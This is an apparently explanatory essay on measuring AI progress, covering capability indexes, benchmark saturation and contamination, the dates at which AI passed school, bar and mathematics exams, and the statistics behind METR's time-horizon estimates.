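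The mix of tests probably matters for existing indexes too. Anthropic's capability index differs from Epoch's. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's contains more programming and other tasks that a model carries out as an agent, while Epoch's depends more on maths at the upper end.

Lewis thinks something like this may explain the 2024 trend break. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks, mostly in maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, where such models do well. He found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier benchmarks do. The ECI's formula corrects for sharpness, but only if its assumption about the shape of the curve is right and the newer tests measure the same general ability as the older ones.

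Epoch AI had described the break in the ECI as consistent with a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024. But Lewis argues that time horizons could be distorted in the same way. METR, the research organisation that measures them, combines a set of very short tasks with sets of longer ones, and the trend steepens at about the point where models have finished the short tasks. Small gains in reliability compound over many steps, so the same rate of improvement could look faster on the longer tasks.

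The index based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, had no visible break. This fits both Lewis's explanation, because the index uses one benchmark throughout, and Epoch's, that recent training did not concentrate on such problems. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since sharper tests could have appeared while AI really was speeding up. A benchmark that measured models well both before and after 2024 would help settle the matter, but few cover a wide enough range.

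### An audit of the forecasting evidence

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public evidence behind dated AI forecasts, covering 62 AI systems and evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the records did not support the planned analysis without strong additional assumptions.

Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon. Companies keep the compute figures for many leading models secret, and METR had not measured any of the 35 models in the sample whose weights are public. Seven systems are very few for Karnofsky's idea of using compute as a thermometer, because a forecaster needs both figures for the same systems to learn what capability a given amount of compute produces.

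Costa then examined the effect of changing a benchmark's version, using seven systems that had time horizons from both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's test. On average, a gap of ten doublings between two systems on the old version became about twelve on the new one. The 95% confidence interval for this increase in the gap runs from 2% to 39%. At the average increase, a time horizon that doubled every seven months on the old version would double about every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. A forecaster who joined old results to new ones without adjusting them could mistake the change of version for an acceleration.

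A comparison of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, shows how much the choice of scale matters. Costa measured how much the gaps between six models' scores grew or shrank from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, using four ways of expressing a score.

| Way of expressing the score | Gaps on MMLU-Pro relative to gaps on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the odds of a right answer | 0.98 |
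| Probit, a similar S-shaped conversion | 1.04 |
| Percentage of right answers | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 |

On the first two scales, MMLU-Pro is harder, but the gaps between models hardly change. On the last scale, the gaps nearly double. However, MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning, so it may not measure quite the same ability. With so few models, Costa could reliably detect only a stretch of about 25%. Detecting a 10% stretch would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

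The evidence also came from few sources, with METR's time-horizon programme supplying 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). An error in its tasks or methods could affect all 52, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend. The 73% figure is weak evidence about AI research in general, because Costa chose the systems partly to compare compute with time horizons.

Costa doesn't rule out forecasting. A forecast should name the benchmark and its version, the exact model and tools, and how much computing the model may use per question. It should also include a test of how well the same method would have predicted past results.

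### Forecasts that need no interval scale

Many useful forecasts don't need a capability scale. "An AI system will score at least 65 on this 12th-grade exam by the end of 2028" is true or false regardless of how well the score measures intelligence. When Yudkowsky and Christiano gave their chances of an AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, they needed a contest, a medal cutoff and a date, but no theory of mathematical ability. Cotra's definition of transformative AI also avoids a capability scale, because it refers to economic growth, which has its own units.

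Lewis recommends this approach for broader questions too. Someone who wants to know whether AI makes cyberattacks more dangerous can look at the number of incidents and the cost of insurance, which are imperfect indicators but have clear units.

Models can also be ranked without a scale, at least when one model leads on most tests. People can sometimes rank the gaps between models too. Lewis compares this to democracy. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly much larger than the first, even without a unit of democracy. But this method fails when the gaps are similar in size, as they are in a claim that AI progress has sped up by 30%.

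The objection affects the four meanings of smooth progress differently. It doesn't affect **order**, because we can check whether AI passed the grade 8 exam before the grade 10 exam without a scale of capability. **Predictability** is also unaffected for any event with a date and a pass mark.

Years are a fixed unit, so it is clear what it means for the dates of exam passes to be evenly spaced. Even spacing in capability is undefined, because nobody can say whether grades 8 and 10 are as far apart for AI as grades 10 and 12. Continuity has the same problem. A rise from 25 to 85 is a jump in marks, but its size in capability depends on the scale. Since AI models arrive as separate releases, every record of them consists of steps, and a change of scale can make any step look large or small.

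### Justifying a scale by its predictions

A forecaster who wants to predict when AI will pass an exam still has to extend a trend, and the forecast depends on the scale used. Suppose AI scores 50%, 73% and 88% in successive years, and the question is when it will reach 95%. Extending the latest gain of 15 points a year puts the date about half a year away, while extending the trend on the S-shaped curve puts it one year away. Everyone can check within a year which forecast was closer, unlike in a dispute about what capability really is.

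We therefore have reason to trust a scale that makes good predictions, including predictions of things outside it. The capability number from Ho and colleagues explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that the number measures something general, although time horizons come from related kinds of test and may share its distortions.

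Successful prediction doesn't prove that the steps on the index are equal. If a straight line predicts the index well, an exponential curve will predict an exponentially stretched version of it equally well, and both will give the same date for any given model level. The straight line is easier to use, which is a good reason to forecast with it but doesn't show that capability is growing at a constant rate. Similarly, a trend break shows only that a rule that used to give accurate dates now gives inaccurate ones.

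Thermometry once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol do not expand perfectly evenly, so thermometers that use them give slightly different readings, and neither kind works at every temperature people want to measure. Lewis recounts how scientists arrived at a true temperature scale by improving their theories and instruments in turn. He thinks AI researchers could do the same, but from a harder starting point. Different liquids gave nearly the same readings, whereas the ECI and time horizons have completely different shapes. Thermometer makers could also check their instruments against the freezing and boiling points of water, but AI researchers have few such fixed points.

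The *ADELE technical blog* offers ADeLe's scales as an alternative to factors extracted from existing scores. The scales are more stable than those factors because new models cannot shift levels that researchers have already defined. But the steps between levels are not necessarily equal, so a model that climbs one level a year may not be improving at a constant rate.

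## Were human exams passed in order and at an even pace?

To test for order and even spacing, a forecaster needs only the date on which AI first passed each exam, not a scale of capability. These dates are rough because researchers choose when to test AI on an exam. Usually we know only the last recorded failure and the first recorded pass, and the true date lies somewhere between them.

### School science, 2014 to 2019

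The closest equivalent to Karnofsky's exam ladder is Project Aristo, which the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence launched in 2014. Its systems answered questions from New York State's Regents science exams for grades 4, 8 and 12. The first system scored well below 50% on 4th-grade questions. *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* (2016) reported that a later version scored 71.3% on 4th-grade questions it had not seen before. In the same year, the best AI system scored only 59.3% on an 8th-grade exam.

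*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) then reported 91.6% on grade 8 and more than 83% on grade 12. The same system took the exams for every grade without being retuned. On exams from 2017 to 2019, which were not in the original data, it averaged 92.8% for grade 4 and 93.3% for grade 8.

An overall score of 65% meets New York's standards. By that measure, AI passed the grade 4 exam by 2016, the grade 8 exam between 2016 and 2019, and the grade 12 exam by 2019. If AI had taken two years per grade, as on the imaginary ladder, these passes would have been eight years apart. The 2019 system scored slightly lower on grade 12 than on grade 8, as a pupil might, but no lower on grade 8 than on grade 4.

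Scores in all three grades probably rose together after 2016 because one new method improved them all. Aristo combined eight programs that each chose an answer. One older program searched a collection of texts for a sentence that stated the question and an option together, and another measured how strongly the words of the question and the option were associated. The newest used BERT and RoBERTa, language models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Clark and colleagues trained these models further, first on general reading comprehension and then on science questions. The model scored each option using the question and some background sentences, and the program chose the option with the highest score.

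The language models came to dominate Aristo's results on every test. A better command of English helps with both 4th-grade and 12th-grade questions, so there was no longer much reason to expect AI to progress one grade at a time.

However, Clark and colleagues did not give Aristo the exam questions that had diagrams or required written answers. The table shows what remained, and the share of the whole exam Aristo would have answered correctly if it had failed every omitted question.

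| Grade | Share of questions included | Score on those questions | Right answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | about 93% | 42% |
| 8 | 25% | 91.6% | 23% |
| 12 | 40% | 83% | 33% |

Under this harsh assumption, Aristo would have failed all three exams. It would also have done better on the 12th-grade exam than on the 8th-grade one, because the 8th-grade exam relies most on diagrams. The order in which AI passes these exams therefore depends partly on the mix of question types.

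The order also depends on what researchers train a system to do. Children learn to count long before 8th grade, but Aristo scored 6% on simple counting questions, such as how many objects someone is holding after picking up two and dropping one. Guessing would have scored about 25%. Aristo did worse because it often chose "three", which was rarely right. Clark and colleagues knew from other experiments that, with training, it could answer such questions almost perfectly.

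### Fifty-seven subjects at once, 2020 to 2026

After Aristo, researchers increasingly tested language models on many subjects at once. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert-level performance at 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score of human candidates on the original exams where it was available and educated guesses elsewhere.

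GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in September 2020. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for Chinchilla. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, just over three points below the expert estimate. The score rose by about 16 points a year between the first two results and 19 between the last two, which is close to an even pace. By May 2026, MMLU had saturated. The top models scored above 88% and differed by less than the measurement noise, according to *The Eval Set That Got Easier While You Weren't Looking* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co.

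GPT-3's scores on individual subjects were less orderly than the average suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues remarked that it learned subjects in an order unlike the one in which they are usually taught. It scored 47.4% on college medicine and 35.0% on college mathematics, but only 29.9% on elementary mathematics. The comparison within mathematics is weak, because both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. If each test had 100 questions, the minimum for any subject, the standard error of the gap would be about 6.6 points, which is larger than the 5.1-point gap. The comparison between college medicine and elementary mathematics is much stronger. GPT-3 had learned many medical facts from text but could not reliably carry out a calculation, even when it could state the rule.

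Progress between later models was also uneven. Chinchilla beat its predecessor, Gopher, by 7.6 points overall and scored above 90% in four subjects, including international law and sociology. But it did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios.

### GPT-4's exam results, 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for about thirty school, university-entrance and professional exams. OpenAI kept the questions that required written answers or included images, so these exams were more complete than the ones Aristo took. It did no training specifically for these exams. The table shows five of them in the order Americans usually take them. Advanced Placement (AP) exams cover university-level material in high school, the SAT is for university applicants, and the GRE is for applicants to graduate school.

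| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| SAT Math | 590 of 800 | 700 of 800 |
| GRE Verbal | 154 of 170 | 169 of 170 |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |

GPT-4 passed the bar exam but did worse than at least three-quarters of the high-school students who took AP English Literature. If 3 out of 5 counts as a pass, GPT-3.5 passed ten of the fifteen AP exams and GPT-4 passed thirteen. Both models failed the two English exams.

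Within a single subject, GPT-4's results followed the human order of difficulty more closely. On theory papers for wine waiters, it scored 92% at the introductory level, 86% at the next and 77% at the advanced level. On programming problems from the website LeetCode, it solved 76% of the easy ones, 26% of the medium ones and 7% of the hard ones.

Two American mathematics contests are an apparent exception. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, which is for students up to 10th grade, and 60 out of 150 on the harder AMC 12. Both contests have 25 questions worth six points each, so if GPT-4 answered every question, it got five right on the AMC 10 and ten on the AMC 12. That difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

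AI models also went quickly from failing the bar exam to passing it. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* found in December 2022 that GPT-3.5 was not yet passing the multiple-choice part. GPT-4 passed the full exam three months later.

OpenAI placed GPT-4's bar score in the top 10% of candidates, which was probably much too high. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this figure matches results from the February sitting in Illinois, when most candidates are retaking an exam they have already failed. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeaters. Martínez compared the same score with other groups:

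| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 15th |

A lower percentile doesn't change when GPT-4 passed, because passing depends on the score. But a forecaster who reads "top 10%" as a level of legal ability would place GPT-4 well above a typical new lawyer, when its score was about average for one. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays, which carry half the marks, had been graded. The pass is therefore a little less certain than the headline suggested.

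### From contest mathematics to open problems, 2021 to 2026

Mathematics has the longest run of levels, from school arithmetic to problems nobody has solved. Progress at the contest level was very uneven. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* describes results on MATH, a set of high-school contest problems. The best model scored about 7% in January 2021, and no published result improved on that for almost a year and a half. Then a single paper raised the record to 50% at the end of June 2022. Computer science students had scored between 40% and 90% on a sample of the problems, so that paper moved the best published AI score from far below the weakest student's to above it. The rise was less abrupt than the published results suggest, because an earlier unpublished result had reached about 20%.

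AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad three years later, in July 2025. That month, Epoch AI added a harder tier, Tier 4, to its benchmark FrontierMath. Leading models had solved less than 2% of the problems in the original three tiers when these appeared in November 2024. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the original tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics.

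henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains how mathematicians wrote the Tier 4 problems. Most were professors or postdoctoral researchers. Each did a few weeks of research in their own field and condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch AI's website suggested that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. The best models came close to a perfect score in fourteen months.

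| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The largest rise in the table coincides with a change in the test. OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected, so Epoch AI used two AI models to look for suspect problems and asked mathematicians to review them. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the new version corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, together about 40% of the 48 that Epoch AI had been using to score models.

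If all 19 of those problems originally had a wrong answer in the key, a flawless mathematician would have scored only 60%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 right answers would be 62% of the 29 sound problems, so correcting the test could account for about half of the apparent rise from 38% to 83%. That is an upper limit, since some corrections may not have changed the answer. Even so, a forecaster who plotted the published scores would have seen a sharper jump than the models' improvement alone produced.

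Removing seven problems left 41, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers. It solved the one problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, told Epoch AI that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated.

Above that level there are only open problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had already helped to solve some long-standing ones by its release, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. These results go beyond what any graded exam can test and came within months of the near-perfect score on Tier 4.

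Open problems still vary enormously in how hard they are for AI. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a benchmark of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, within a fixed budget. According to henry, Astra solved only two. The benchmark is much harder than Tier 4, partly because Epoch AI chose only problems that were still open in August 2026, which excluded every Erdős problem that AI had already solved.

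### The dates side by side

The table lists the main results. A "miss" is the last recorded result below the human level shown. Saturation applies only to a fixed set of questions, so exams with new questions each year have no saturation entry.

| Exam | Human level | Last recorded miss | First recorded pass | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, grade 4 (partial paper) | 65% | 2014 | 2016 | New papers |
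| Science, grade 8 (partial paper) | 65% | 2016 | 2019 | New papers |
| Science, grade 12 (partial paper) | 65% | None | 2019 | New papers |
| AP Calculus BC | 3 of 5 | GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | New papers |
| Uniform Bar Exam | Pass | December 2022 | March 2023 | New papers |
| MMLU | 89.8% (experts) | March 2023 | After March 2023 | By May 2026 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold medal | July 2024 | July 2025 | New papers |
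| FrontierMath Tier 4 | None set | – | 2026 (first score above 50%) | September 2026 |

If exams are ranked by stage of education, the school science results fit the order but later results do not. For example, GPT-4 passed the bar exam more than two years before any AI system won gold in a contest for school students.

That ranking may be unfair, because the Olympiad is for a tiny elite and most law graduates eventually pass the bar. Ranking exams by how few people can pass them puts the bar exam first, then Olympiad gold, then research-level mathematics, which is the order in which AI managed them. But GPT-4 passed the bar exam and failed AP English Literature, which far more people can pass. The human order therefore describes AI progress fairly well within mathematics but badly between subjects.

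The gaps are uneven under either ranking. AI may have reached the standard for grades 8 and 12 in the same year. The first model on record to pass AP Calculus was also the first on record to pass the bar exam, although about seven years of study separate the two for an American lawyer. In mathematics, AI took about three years to get from half marks on MATH to Olympiad gold, and another fourteen months to reach 97.6% on Tier 4. If the gaps had been equal, that last result would have come in the summer of 2028.

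How quickly AI scores rise also varies from test to test. MMLU scores took two and a half years to rise from 44% to 86%, while Tier 4 scores rose from 5% to 98% in less than half that time. The faster rise on the harder test is consistent with an acceleration in AI progress but doesn't prove one. Tier 4 problems may be closer to one another in difficulty than MMLU questions, which mix elementary and professional material, and scores rise faster on a test with a narrower range of difficulty.

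### How soon benchmarks saturate

A wider set of benchmarks gives some idea of how typical these cases are. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 29 of their 60 language benchmarks, including 14 where the leading models were almost impossible to tell apart. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% had saturated, as had 55% of those more than five years old. Many benchmarks therefore saturate early, but nearly half of the old ones still separate the best models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, also states that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

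The difference between old and new benchmarks was not statistically significant by itself. When Akhtar and colleagues considered many properties together, a benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of length is partly built into their saturation index, because a longer test has a smaller standard error. Scores of 95% and 92% give an index of about 0.86 with 400 questions, but 0.48 with 10,000.

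Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests that required models to write an answer. The study can't show whether benchmarks saturate at regular intervals, because it uses one set of leaderboard scores for each benchmark and doesn't record when each one saturated.

### Leaked questions

If a model's training data included an exam's questions, the model could pass that exam sooner than it otherwise would, or the exam could seem easier than another of the same grade. Researchers checked for such leaks in several ways.

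Clark and colleagues used exams from years that their data did not cover, and Aristo's scores hardly changed. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had memorised MMLU. If it had, the memorised questions should have been easy for it to predict word by word, and the subjects with the most predictable questions should have had the highest scores. They found the opposite, with a correlation of −0.56. But they tested only GPT-3, and later models were trained on internet text from after the questions had been online for years.

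OpenAI scored GPT-4's exams with and without the questions that had appeared in its training data, and reported the lower score. It was less strict with some benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM-8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, but its training data included part of the GSM-8K training set. OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally got into the training data, and withheld the BIG-Bench results.

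FrontierMath allows a more direct comparison between problems a developer could see and problems it could not. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from that access, they should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the withheld 20. On the three easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of those it could not. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the withheld 20.

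Keeping questions secret doesn't stop a benchmark from saturating, either. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private.

Leaks probably changed when models passed some exams, but not the overall pattern. MMLU scores were rising by 16 to 19 points a year, so a leak that added five points would bring a score forward by about three or four months. That matters for exams passed a few months apart, but not for those passed several years apart. Leaks also can't easily explain why GPT-4 did so badly in English literature, since essays about well-known books are plentiful online.

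### Which exams researchers tried

The choice of exams is a more serious problem for measuring the spacing between passes. New York sets Regents science exams only in grades 4, 8 and 12, so Aristo could not have recorded a pass in grade 5 or 6. OpenAI published GPT-4's results on about thirty exams at once, so many of them have the same date. A forecaster can't tell from those results whether a model trained six months earlier would have passed half of the exams.

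Researchers also tend to stop reporting on exams that AI keeps failing. Clark and colleagues mention a Japanese project to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam with AI. It ended in 2016, partly because its developers could not build a machine that understood meaning broadly enough. If most of the exams people remember are ones AI went on to pass, progress will look steadier than it was.

The choice of subject affects the results, even among current models. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set the record on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on the software version. Most of the recent results collected here come from mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and AI has advanced unusually fast. If the exams had been essay papers, AI would have passed them on different dates, and perhaps in a different order.

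Researchers could still fill some of the gaps by giving complete exam papers from every grade to a series of older models. Many models from 2018 to 2022 are still available, and their scores would show whether AI passed the school grades one at a time. Current models would pass most of the papers at the first attempt, so their results would not show the order in which earlier models learned to pass them.

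## Does human working time give a steadier scale than school grades?

School grades rank exams by the age at which children study for them, and AI passed those exams at uneven intervals. Tasks can also be ranked by how long they take a skilled person, which is one of the orders Karnofsky suggested in 2021. METR has tracked AI progress this way since March 2025, using time horizons.

A scale based on human working time has no upper limit, unlike exam scores and school grades, because there is always a longer task. It also uses the same unit for every task.

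### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks that a computer can score, nearly all in software and AI research. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are research problems that take eight hours each.

| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
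| 3 seconds | Say which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster |

They then timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

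Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Where a task gave a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at the level of human performance. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues used for their capability scale. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Unlike the capability scale, this one sets difficulty from human times, without using AI results. The logarithm of human time explained about four-fifths of the variation in the models' average success.

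A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

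### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Solving for the length of task gives:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a model's 50% horizon, *h*, is one hour. If β is 1, the odds that it completes a task of length *t* are *h*/*t*, so the odds reach 4 to 1, an 80% chance, on a 15-minute task. A smaller β flattens the curve and shortens the tasks the model can complete 80% of the time.

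| Success rate | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length if β = 1 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Task length if β = 0.6 | 10 hours | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 2 seconds |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a roughly tenfold gap. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon would take nearly two years to reach 12 hours.

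*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether the gap arises because an AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. A model that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes. This roughly fits the earlier models, but Opus 4.6 fails short tasks more often, relative to long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict.

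The 99% column is calculated, not measured. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score 99%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### From seven months to 3.6

On a logarithmic scale, the horizons in the 2025 paper lie close to a straight line, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. They doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. o3 was already clearly above the line. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

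METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks and reported a still faster pace than the long-run trend.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | From 2019 | 207 days |
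| METR, January 2026 | From 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Recent trend | about 110 days (3.6 months) |

Most of the difference between the rows comes from the periods they cover, because horizons grew faster in later years, but the choice of tasks also matters. The doubling time from 2023 onward was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the revision therefore measures a slightly different trend.

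A small difference in doubling time soon becomes a large difference in horizon. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Twenty months later, in November 2026, it would be about 7 hours if it had doubled every seven months, 32 hours at every four months, and 47 hours at every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours, which is almost four times the seven-month projection and much closer to the four-month one.

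However, the 27-hour and one-hour figures come from different tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 on the old tasks was 12 hours. A forecaster who drew a line from that estimate to the 27 hours in November would get a doubling time of nearly eight months and conclude that progress had slowed to less than half the rate METR reports. Either the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, or the 12-hour estimate was too high, which there is some reason to suspect.

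### Few long tasks and wide intervals

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the central figure literally. The set had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, the data show that its horizon is long but barely limit how long it could be.

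The estimate then depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, which can produce odd results. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. Under the formula, success on very easy tasks is nearly certain, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is four hours when the slope β is 1 and ten hours when β is 0.6.

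The choice of tasks made an even larger difference. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because those tasks included a handful of research problems it had solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks. If the true horizon in February was about 7 hours, the rise to 27 hours in November implies a doubling time of 4.7 months instead of nearly eight.

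Kwa and colleagues had already pointed out that an unusually hard set of tasks lowers the estimates for all models together, so the slope of the trend is more certain than any single horizon. This is right for the long record, but it is less reassuring for the latest models, because some of these choices affected Opus 4.6 much more than they affected earlier models. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the old tasks. The harder tasks in the November update were a response to this limit, though they made comparison with the past more difficult.

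### Errors in the human times

The human times are rough. METR estimates that, 80% of the time, a single person's time is within a factor of three of a task's true length and a researcher's guess is within a factor of four. The longest tasks rely most on guesses. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest listed times are also likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

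Counting failed human attempts has the opposite effect. Of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, 272 failed, and METR left those out when it calculated task times. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in November and found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR defends leaving them out on the grounds that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length.

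ErnestScribbler's main result is that the doubling time is much more robust than the horizons. Doubling times changed by less than 10% across all the variations, but an error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because if every task really takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the line moves up without getting steeper.

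This protection fails if the error grows with task length. Suppose METR had timed stronger people on its harder tasks, so that tasks listed at 16 hours would take its usual testers 32 hours, while the times for one-hour tasks were correct. If a series of models went from one hour to a listed 16 hours in 16 months, its time horizon would have doubled five times instead of four, and the true doubling time would be 3.2 months instead of four. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

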